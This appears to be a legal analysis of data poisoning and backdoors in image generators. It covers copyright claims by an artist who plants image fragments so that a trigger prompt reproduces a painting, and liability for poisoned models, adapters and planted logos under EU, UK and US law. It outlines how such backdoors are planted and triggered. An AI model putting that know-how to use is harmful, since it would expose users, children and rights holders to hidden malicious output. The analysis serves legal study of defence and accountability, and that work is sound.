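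The artist must also show that the company copied the painting rather than arriving at a similar picture independently. Plaintiffs usually prove this by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two pictures are alike. This company never had the whole painting, but it downloaded the parts, and someone who copies from a copy still copies the original. That should be enough to prove copying of the coat and the lantern. It is less clear whether the company copied the composition, because no planted picture contained it. The artist could argue that the layout was in the data too, since Guo and colleagues found that each part roughly keeps its position in the planted pictures.

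The two pictures must then be substantially similar in their expression, because copyright does not protect ideas. Anyone may paint a lighthouse keeper with a lantern. A court would therefore disregard similarities that the trigger prompt's description alone could have produced and compare the particular face, coat and light. An SSCD score would not determine whether the pictures are substantially similar. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a dispute over legal summaries used to train an AI search tool, the trial judge compared thousands of texts without needing an expert, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The artist can pick the closest match from several hundred outputs, since one infringing copy is enough for liability.

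Copying an important part of a picture can infringe copyright even when the rest looks different. Wang and colleagues are therefore optimistic in treating the planted pictures themselves as free of copyright problems because each scores low on similarity to the original. The company may have infringed as soon as it downloaded the lantern, unless the artist had given permission.

### Who made the copy?

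A direct infringer must be the one who caused the copying, a requirement US courts call volitional conduct. It doesn't concern intention, so an innocent copier is liable too. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company ran video recorders for its customers at its own premises. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the federal appeals court covering California asked whether a company had done more than run its website, for example by selecting the material or instigating the copying.

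By these tests the artist looks a lot like the copier, because the artist chose the painting, wrote the prompt and started the program. But unlike a video recorder, which is empty until a customer records something, the generator has already learned the lantern from data the company chose. Disney and Universal make a similar point in their 2025 lawsuit against Midjourney over pictures of their characters. They compare the service to a vending machine that the company stocks and the customer operates. US courts have not settled who counts as the copier when an image generator makes the picture.

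A lot in this lawsuit depends on who makes the copy. If it is the person who types the prompt, then the artist made it, and owners cannot infringe their own copyright.

If the company made the copy, the artist's request for it doesn't automatically excuse the company. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a portrait studio sent an investigator to a shop with copyrighted photographs to see whether the shop would copy them. The shop did, and a federal appeals court held that the copies infringed because the investigator was trying to stop the copying, not permit it. An artist who only tests a model can rely on this case, but it helps much less if the artist also arranged for the model to learn the picture.

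### Cox v. Sony

A company can also be liable for somebody else's infringement. Until recently, US appeals courts generally held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this form of liability, called contributory infringement, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026). Cox, an internet provider, had received 163,148 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally, and a jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court reversed the finding of liability. It held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that this intent can be shown only if the provider actively encouraged infringement or the service has no substantial lawful use.

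Knowledge of infringement is therefore no longer enough. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a test appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. An image generator has substantial lawful uses, so a plaintiff would need evidence that the company encouraged infringement, such as advertisements showing protected characters. Midjourney has cited *Cox* in asking the court to narrow the studios' case. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, Law360 reported in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

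Vicarious liability, the other kind of secondary liability, does not require knowledge. The company must profit directly from the infringement and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Cox won this part of the case on appeal because it charged a flat fee whatever its customers did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. A generator that charges by the picture comes closer to direct profit, and a company that can block prompts has more control than an internet provider. But the company would still have to earn money because infringing pictures attract customers, and this picture would attract hardly anyone.

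Neither kind helps the artist in the original story, because both require an infringement by another person and the artist is the only other person involved.

### Fair use after the 2025 and 2026 rulings

Even a proven copy does not infringe if it is fair use, which depends mainly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not allege that users received copies of their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, nobody could get the model to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The company could cite both rulings to defend its training, but they would help much less in defending the output, because the artist can show the court a copy that the model produced.

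The *Bartz* judge did not, however, accept fair use for the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents rightsholders, argues in a court brief that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against a developer. That argument wouldn't apply to a company that downloaded pictures from where the artist had put them.

In the first appeals ruling on AI training, however, the Third Circuit upheld the judgment against Ross Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). To compete with Westlaw, a legal research service, Ross had trained its tool on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. The court called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

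The ruling's reach is now in dispute. Madigan (2026), writing on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, takes the view stated in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. OpenAI, which is being sued by the New York Times and other news publishers, told the court that its own training is different, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The US government has also argued in that case against broad liability for training, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The judge had not ruled by early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

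For the planted painting, the effect on the market may matter most. If only the artist has seen the output, it has replaced no sales. Courts also ask what would happen if such copying became widespread. A generator that gave anyone a close copy for a few cents could compete with prints, but people would have to type the long trigger prompt to get one.

### What the artist's own conduct does to the claim

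The closest precedent is probably *Field v. Google* (2006), which did not involve AI. Blake Field, a lawyer, put 51 of his own works on a website. He knew that a simple instruction would stop Google from storing copies and showing them to users, but he left it out and sued. The judge found that he had set out to manufacture a claim, and ruled for Google on several separate grounds: Google's users made the copies when they clicked, Field had impliedly licensed the copying, his conduct barred him from claiming infringement, and the use was fair.

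An implied licence is permission that a court infers from conduct. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI cites *Field* in arguing that publishers impliedly licensed the ChatGPT feature that reads web pages. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking OpenAI's programs and by suing. Our artist couldn't make either argument, because the artist never objected and took deliberate steps to get the pictures copied.

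The dispute would then be about how far the permission goes. Google showed Field's pages as he had posted them, while the generator produces a painting that nobody posted. The artist could argue that permission to train on a picture of a market stall with a lantern is not permission to sell the painting. That would be a good argument if the artist had not planned the result, but the planning weakens it.

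The artist may even have given express permission, because published fine-tuning sets often come with an open licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the pictures. Under such a licence, the artist could hardly claim that the download infringed copyright, but it is arguable whether an output that reassembles the parts counts as an adaptation of the pictures.

Estoppel fits the facts even better than a licence. It bars a claim when the plaintiff knew the truth and led the defendant to act, and the defendant, not knowing the truth, relied on the plaintiff's conduct to its detriment. Here the artist knew what was in the pictures and meant the company to train on them. The company didn't know, and may now have to retrain its model. It would still need to show that it relied on something the artist did, which is easier with a published dataset than with a few pictures among billions.

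The defence of unclean hands would mainly threaten the artist's request for an injunction. Under this rule, a court won't help someone who has behaved badly in the matter at issue. Courts disagree about whether it can also defeat a claim for money. Copyright misuse seems a poorer fit, because it is mostly aimed at owners who use a copyright to restrain competition, for example through their licence terms. Ross raised both copyright misuse and innocent infringement as defences, and Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the trial judge rejected them.

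Lack of damage is not a complete defence. A court that finds infringement can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service. The award is per work, not per copy, so a thousand outputs of the same painting would count once. If the company had no reason to know that it was infringing, the court may reduce the award to $200, which might not cover the artist's filing fee. The artist's main leverage is the threat of an order against the whole model, which might persuade the company to settle. The artist's own conduct matters most when a court decides whether to grant that order.

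### The New York Times's prompts and Prenda Law's films

The New York Times attached 100 examples of copied text to its complaint against OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) replied that nobody can use ChatGPT to get Times articles at will in normal use. It alleged that the Times had paid someone to produce the examples by exploiting a bug with "deceptive prompts", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The Times called this false and irrelevant, and said it had only typed in the first words or sentences of its articles.

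In its 2026 memorandum, OpenAI says that its expert found 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million real conversations, or 0.00012%. It also says that experts for some of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works. These are one party's figures in a case that is still open, but the same objection would be stronger against our artist, because the rate of copying among real users would probably be zero.

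Otherwise the comparison favours the Times. It didn't put its articles into the training data to have them copied, and it says it objected. If its prompts brought out text that the model had memorized, they revealed something OpenAI had done, whereas the artist's prompts reveal that the artist planted the images.

The Prenda Law case is closer on that point. The firm's lawyers, John Steele and Paul Hansmeier, uploaded pornographic films to file-sharing sites, including some they had made for the purpose. They then sued the people who downloaded them and collected about $6 million, mostly in settlements from people who paid to keep their names out of court papers. They used shell companies to hide their interest in the films. Both pleaded guilty to fraud and money-laundering charges, and in 2019 Hansmeier was sentenced to 14 years in prison and Steele to five.

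Like the artist, Prenda set out copyrighted works as bait and planned to profit from the copying. But Prenda offered whole films to people who wanted those films, while the company collected pictures in bulk without seeking any particular painting. The artist can also argue, as Prenda could not, that the output goes beyond what anyone offered.

The criminal case depended on deception. An artist who told the court everything would not be repeating that deception, but would give the company every defence described above, so it is hard to see how anyone could win this lawsuit honestly. An artist who kept quiet, or swore that the company had taken the painting without permission, would risk sanctions and possibly prosecution.

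### A stranger, an ordinary user and a warning

The outcome changes a good deal with who planted the pictures, and less with who typed the prompt:

| Facts | Defences based on the artist's conduct | Liability for the output | Statutory damages for one painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artist plants and prompts | Strong | Doubtful, since the artist may be the copier | Probably none |
| The artist plants, a user prompts | Still strong | User or company, if the defences fail | Low |
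| A stranger plants, a user prompts | None | User or company | $200 to $30,000 |
| A stranger plants, and the company ignores a warning | None | User or company | Up to $150,000 |

If a stranger planted the work, the artist is an ordinary victim. The company is still directly liable even if it was deceived, because copyright infringement doesn't require fault, though its innocence may reduce the damages. It could try to recover its losses from the stranger, who also infringed by copying and publishing the pieces. *Olan Mills* would support treating the output as the company's infringement even if the artist typed the prompt to check a suspicion, provided the court finds that the company made the output.

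If an ordinary user gets the painting, the company can no longer object that only the plaintiff ever saw it. But the user may also be an infringer, so the company could face a claim of secondary liability. If a court regards the user as the copier, it would apply *Cox*, and the company would probably win unless it had promoted such uses.

A warning matters less for contributory liability than it used to. In April 2025 the judge in the Times case let contributory claims proceed partly because the newspaper had notified the companies before suing, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). After *Cox*, notice alone can't support such a claim. A warning still matters if the company is the direct infringer, because copying that continues afterwards is more likely to be wilful. A warning can also end an implied licence. In *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), a judge accepted that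 an author had impliedly licensed search engines to store his pages but let him pursue a claim over copies they kept showing after he had sued. So an artist who planted the pictures might do better by sending a warning and suing only over later copying, although a court could still hold the planting against them.

### Proving who planted the pictures

All this assumes that the company finds out. It would start by searching its training data for the phrases in the artist's prompt. CopyrightShield, which Guo and colleagues designed partly to provide evidence of responsibility, could help find suspicious pictures but can't identify who made them.

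The painting itself may help show that the artist planted the images. The attack is meant for a picture that the model has never trained on, so the artist would want one that isn't already widely available online. If the planted lantern exactly matches the one in an unpublished file, few people could have copied it. Domain purchases, upload accounts and the records of the image service that generated the new scenes could provide the remaining evidence. If the painting had been widely published, the artist could plausibly blame a stranger.

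The company could demand these records in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. The artist's lawyers might refuse to disclose their unsuccessful prompts, since US law protects work done to prepare for litigation. A California judge accepted this argument for authors' prompts to ChatGPT in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024. In the Midjourney case, a judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI but found other requests irrelevant or protected, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The protection should not extend to the planted pictures, because they are part of the dispute itself rather than preparation for litigating it, though the artist might well claim otherwise.

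The artist can also seek discovery from the company. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a judge approved a protocol requiring Midjourney to copy the pictures and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model to storage that the studios' lawyers control. A company that had kept no record of its training data would have trouble answering the artist's claim, and even more trouble proving that the artist planted the images deliberately.

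Output logs would show whether anyone else got the painting. If a search of 20 million randomly chosen outputs found no copy, the true rate would very probably be below 3 in 20 million. Keeping such logs has drawbacks, and OpenAI (2025) objected that handing over 20 million conversations would expose the private information of people with no part in the case. Deleting them carries legal risk. In July 2026, The New York Times (2026) and other publishers asked the court to tell the jury that OpenAI had deleted billions of logs, and to bar OpenAI from disputing what those logs might have shown.

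### Who pays under the contracts

A contract can move the cost of a lawsuit from one party to another, but it can't take away the rights of an owner who never agreed to it. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot services against copyright claims over output, provided they kept the built-in filters on and did not try to produce infringing material. Such a promise would protect a business that innocently published the lighthouse keeper and then faced a claim from the artist. Someone who downloads an open model usually gets no indemnity, because the licence offers the model "as is".

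Some terms put the cost on the user instead. Midjourney has warned in its terms that it will recover its losses from users who knowingly infringe. The artist has to accept the company's terms before using the model, unless anybody can download it. If those terms make users pay for claims that arise from their own use, the company could ask the artist to reimburse it for the artist's own lawsuit. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause against a consumer, but it would have less reason to sympathize with one who planted the images.

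A developer can also ask whoever supplies its training images to guarantee that no one else has rights in them, and to pay if someone does. Such a guarantee offers some protection when it comes from an established picture agency, but a poisoner would choose to upload a free dataset from an anonymous account, whose guarantee would be worthless.

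## Liability for illegal, harmful or promotional output

Copyright law helps only the owner of a copied picture. A person shown an explicit or hateful image, or a shop whose catalogue carries an unwanted logo, needs a different kind of claim. Three hypothetical cases illustrate the law as of 5 December 2026. In the first, a nine-year-old types "a photo of a cat" into a drawing app and gets a nude. In the second, a shop that sells its own backpacks publishes generated catalogue pictures that show another company's logo on the bags. In the third, a greeting-card company loads a stranger's watercolour adapter into its image service, and customers who ask for Jewish New Year cards get antisemitic caricatures.

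The poisoner is liable, at least in theory, whether the output is illegal, harmful or promotional. Uploading a file that hides harmful behaviour and describing it as a watercolour style is deceit in most legal systems. UK and US law also punish tampering with data on other people's computers, though it is less clear whether this covers someone who puts pictures on their own website and waits for a developer's program to collect them. But victims can rarely collect damages from an anonymous uploader, so they will mostly pursue somebody else.

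### The drawing app and the new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, the app company's main risk comes from the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers software placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the new rules into national law.

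The child's family would have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused the child damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, and the court must consider the needs of the intended users, who here are children. The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Generating a nude in response to a request for a cat seems to qualify, but the company can try to rebut the presumption.

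Proving damage is harder because the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to psychological health, damage to private property, and loss of private data. A child who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder may have a claim, but a week of nightmares probably isn't enough.

Under Article 13 of the directive, the company can't reduce its liability by blaming the poisoner when a defect and the poisoner's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the exploitation of a security flaw as an example. The company also can't exclude liability in its terms of use. As the app's manufacturer, it is liable for defects in the model it built in. The model's developer is liable alongside it, unless the model was free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modified the model and then supplied it commercially also counts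 as a manufacturer. A hosting site is a much less likely defendant, because the platform rules cover sites where consumers buy from traders, not free downloads.

The company's best argument may be that the picture is only information. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The family could reply that the software itself is defective because it doesn't do what it is meant to do. No court seems to have decided this question for an image generator.

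In the US or UK, the family would probably sue for negligence and would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. The poisoner's crime would not automatically excuse the company. US courts generally still hold a defendant liable if the risk of that kind of crime is what made its conduct careless. English courts are more reluctant to hold a defendant liable for a stranger's deliberate wrong, but they make exceptions if the defendant created the danger or took responsibility for the victim. The injury is again an obstacle, because English law requires a recognised psychiatric illness and many US states allow claims for emotional harm alone only in narrow circumstances.

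A product claim would spare the family some of this, but the law is unsettled on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed against the maker of a chatbot app, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas the chatbot expressed. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods, so it probably excludes software that people download or use online.

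### Does the AI Act require protection against poisoning?

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning, but in a rule that will rarely apply to image generators. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components. High-risk systems are mainly those used for tasks such as recruitment, exam marking and border control, or as safety components of other products. Drawing apps and tools for making catalogues are not high-risk, so an image generator would come under Article 15 only if someone built it into a system that is.

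Even then, the duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Product Liability Directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, but the family can't rely on Article 15 for that presumption if it doesn't cover the app.

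Large image generators can count as general-purpose models, whose providers have had duties since August 2025, mostly concerning documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. The security duty in Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a text-to-image model may count as general-purpose from 10²³ operations, so a generator can use up to a hundred times that many in training without being presumed to pose systemic risk.

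*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure but, unlike Article 15, doesn't mention poisoning. It clearly covers protecting the weights from theft, but may not cover checking millions of public pictures for planted ones.

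### Images that are illegal to make or keep

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The July amendment added both kinds of system to the Act's list of prohibited practices. The nude in the drawing app would fall outside both bans if it showed an adult who doesn't exist.

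A provider that did not intend such output breaks the ban only if the system's design or training makes the output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The possible safeguards listed in the recitals include data cleaning, output filters and ways to report abuse. Output from a backdoor triggered by a common phrase is certainly reproducible, since anyone can type the phrase. It is less clear that the output was foreseeable, and a provider that had cleaned its data and filtered its output would have a good defence anyway. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material, and the recitals expressly exclude accidental output.

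In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it a criminal offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so an adapter can count as a generator. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, and this offence was not yet in force in late August 2026.

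Liability for a poisoned adapter depends heavily on what the person knew. Someone who unknowingly downloads or passes on an adapter with a hidden function of this kind has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A host commits no offence by storing a user's file until it knows what the file is, and then it must remove it promptly. People who "make or adapt" a generator have no matching defence, which might worry someone who merges a poisoned adapter into a new one, as Chen and colleagues did in their remixing tests. However, the words "for use for creating" suggest that the person must have had that purpose, and the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the targets as offenders who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers.

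Testing has been legally risky because a tester who succeeds in producing illegal material may commit a crime. Cretu avoids this problem by using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in, but that method can't confirm what a suspect file does. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, announced a defence for testing AI models. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, ministers must create the defence through regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and the clause covers only people whom the government has authorised. In the EU, the new ban allows red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke forbidden output, only where national law provides a defence.

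US federal offences of possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material generally require knowledge, so a user is not guilty of them when a backdoor unexpectedly produces such an image, but may be if they then keep it. An online service must report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once it knows of it, but federal law does not require it to search for such material. Federal law seems to provide no general defence for people who test image generators for this output.

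The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host user content have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A victim could use this rule to take down posted pictures that a poisoned model produced, but not to remove the model itself. The Act doesn't apply to hateful memes or logos.

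### The logo on the backpacks

People who see a logo on a bag in a catalogue take it to show who made the bag, so the shop may well be infringing a trade mark. A logo on a coffee cup in the background would be much less risky. Innocence is generally no defence to infringement in the EU, the UK or the US, though it can reduce what the shop has to pay. In *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that a trade mark owner can claim an infringer's profits without proving wilful infringement, but that the infringer's state of mind is still an important consideration.

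The shop could argue, under the EU rulings raised in Getty's case, that it had no control over a logo it didn't know about, but this argument is weak because the shop chose the pictures and published them. In Jang and colleagues' strongest trigger-free test, the logo appeared in 45% of pictures from one poisoned model. At that rate, about 18 pictures in a catalogue of 40 would contain the logo, and the shop would struggle to claim that it had checked them.

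If the owner of the logo had it planted, the owner has little basis for an infringement complaint, but other people can complain about the advertising. EU and UK consumer law prohibit traders from hiding the commercial purpose of a promotion. Since April 2025, the UK competition authority has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court first. The US Federal Trade Commission treats advertising as deceptive if people can't recognise it as advertising. These rules apply to the brand that paid for the poisoning and to an image service that took money to insert the logo. The shop had no deal with the brand, so it has no connection to disclose, but its pictures still misdescribe the bags and it would have to correct them.

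When a generator adds a brand's logo to its images, it is hard to prove that the brand was behind it. A prankster or competitor could have planted the logo, and generators draw some famous logos without any attack. Payment records or messages would be much better evidence than the images.

False endorsement is a separate claim for people who are falsely shown as endorsing something. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), a radio station had altered a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine, replacing the phone in his hand with a radio that had the station's name on it. Irvine won in the English High Court. An athlete might have a similar claim if a poisoned generator put a sports brand on their shirt and a company used the picture in its advertising. US trade mark law also covers false suggestions of sponsorship or approval.

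The shop can't recover the cost of reprinting the catalogue under the Product Liability Directive, which compensates individuals and doesn't cover lost sales or printing costs by themselves. Negligence law in the US and UK also mostly excludes purely financial losses. The shop could still claim under its contract with the image service, but the contract may exclude liability for output. UK law lets a court strike out such a term in a standard business contract if it is unreasonable.

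### The stranger's adapter and the site that hosted it

The greeting-card company is the obvious defendant because it chose the adapter, ran it and charged for the results, but its customers may have little to claim. In the US, the First Amendment protects most hateful images, and a customer who was only insulted would probably get no more than a refund. In Britain and Germany, crimes of stirring up hatred depend largely on what the offender intended or knew, so the company would face little legal risk until someone complained. The Product Liability Directive makes the company liable for an adapter it built into its service, but only if a customer suffers one of the listed kinds of damage.

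A Jewish customer in Britain might have a stronger claim under the Equality Act 2010. The Act bars businesses from harassing customers on grounds of race, which includes Jewish ethnicity, and unwanted conduct can count as harassment because of its effect, even if nobody intended that effect. It is an open question whether a picture that the company neither planned nor saw counts as its "conduct".

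The developer of the base model has a strong defence, because the model behaves properly without the adapter. Courts applying the directive must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the one at issue, so a developer who encourages users to load adapters can't ignore them entirely. Calling the base model defective because of a third party's adapter would still be hard to justify.

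The hosting site has more protection. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. An uploaded adapter fits this description quite well, but a picture that the site generates with it on its own computers does not, because a company that is even partly responsible for creating content loses the protection for it. No US appeals court seems to have decided how this applies to generated images. Section 230 also doesn't protect against federal criminal charges or most trade mark claims, so it would help little in a dispute over a planted logo.

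In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content until the host knows of it, and then the host has to act quickly. Hosts have no general duty to monitor what users upload. Chen and colleagues twice told Civitai and Liblib how their attack works, but this didn't identify any particular illegal file. A customer who reports the watercolour adapter by name, with the prompt and the picture, gives the site the specific notice relevant to its liability.

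British regulation of generated content is expanding. The law firm Wiggin says the 2026 Act adds an offence of supplying AI chatbots that produce certain prohibited content and a power for ministers to regulate illegal AI-generated content. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026), the regulator Ofcom has also proposed stricter duties for platforms to deal with child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue. These duties were still proposals in November.

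### What published attacks do to the defence "we couldn't have known"

A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen. Carlini and colleagues warned the makers of ten datasets about poisoning in 2023, and Wu and colleagues published their cat prompt the same year. A company could hardly claim in 2026 that nobody could have imagined such an attack. But nobody seems to have documented a poisoned image adapter outside research, so the company can argue that the danger, though known, looked remote.

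US judges sometimes weigh this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose the greeting-card service makes a million pictures a month, ten of them hateful, and that checking them all costs $100. A classifier that recognises 44% of hateful memes, like the one Wu and colleagues cite, would stop between four and five. Leaving it out would be careless if each of those pictures did more than about $23 of harm. The numbers are invented, but they show that even a poor filter can be worth requiring when it is cheap.

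A company can't always defend itself by showing that its competitors take no precautions either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still found the owner at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device. Checking the digital fingerprints of downloaded images is plausibly a comparable precaution today, although it also discards many good images.

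Research can also help the defendant. In the *Silent Branding Attack* experiments, people who looked for planted logos marked hardly any of the poisoned pictures, so a developer who also missed them was not necessarily careless. This defence is weaker for a company that never looked at the model's output.

Published research can deprive a manufacturer of a defence under the Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the company's staff had read it. For software that the manufacturer still controls, the relevant period continues after release, so a paper published next year could end the defence for a model already in use. Member states may remove the defence for some products.

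In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court held that the development risks defence in the 1985 directive does not cover a known risk merely because nobody can find the individual defective item. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but at first had no test to show which bags. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached the same result in 1995 in a case about an exploding mineral water bottle. A developer might similarly argue that everyone knew about poisoning in general but nobody could have found this particular backdoor. If courts treat poisoned models like infected blood, the defence may already be unavailable for attacks described in existing papers, because those papers make the risk known.

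### Strict liability or fault

Legislators are still deciding how far liability without fault should go. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI. In the US, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). It is unclear whether a hateful picture would count as such an action.

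The first argument for strict liability is that carelessness is hard to prove. The child's family can't see the training data and may never learn how the nude got into the model. The app company can demand records from its suppliers, buy insurance and spread the cost over its customers. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to develop new precautions, whereas a negligence rule mostly encourages it to take known ones. The company may even decide that a children's app doesn't need an open-ended image generator.

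Supporters of a fault standard point out that liability can't make companies prevent attacks for which no defence exists. If no reasonable check would have found the backdoor, strict liability makes the company pay for somebody else's crime. Large companies can bear that cost, but small ones may stop releasing models. Claimants could also commit fraud by planting the harmful behaviour and then suing over it. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this risk by letting courts reduce or refuse compensation if the company proves that the injured person was at fault.

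The argument for strict liability seems stronger for the drawing app, because the company chose to serve children and can check every picture before a child sees it, whatever caused the model to draw it. A hosting site can't check uploads as easily. The weight scanner that Chen and colleagues tested raised so many false alarms that a site strictly liable for every hidden function would have to remove a huge number of harmless files or stop accepting uploads from strangers.
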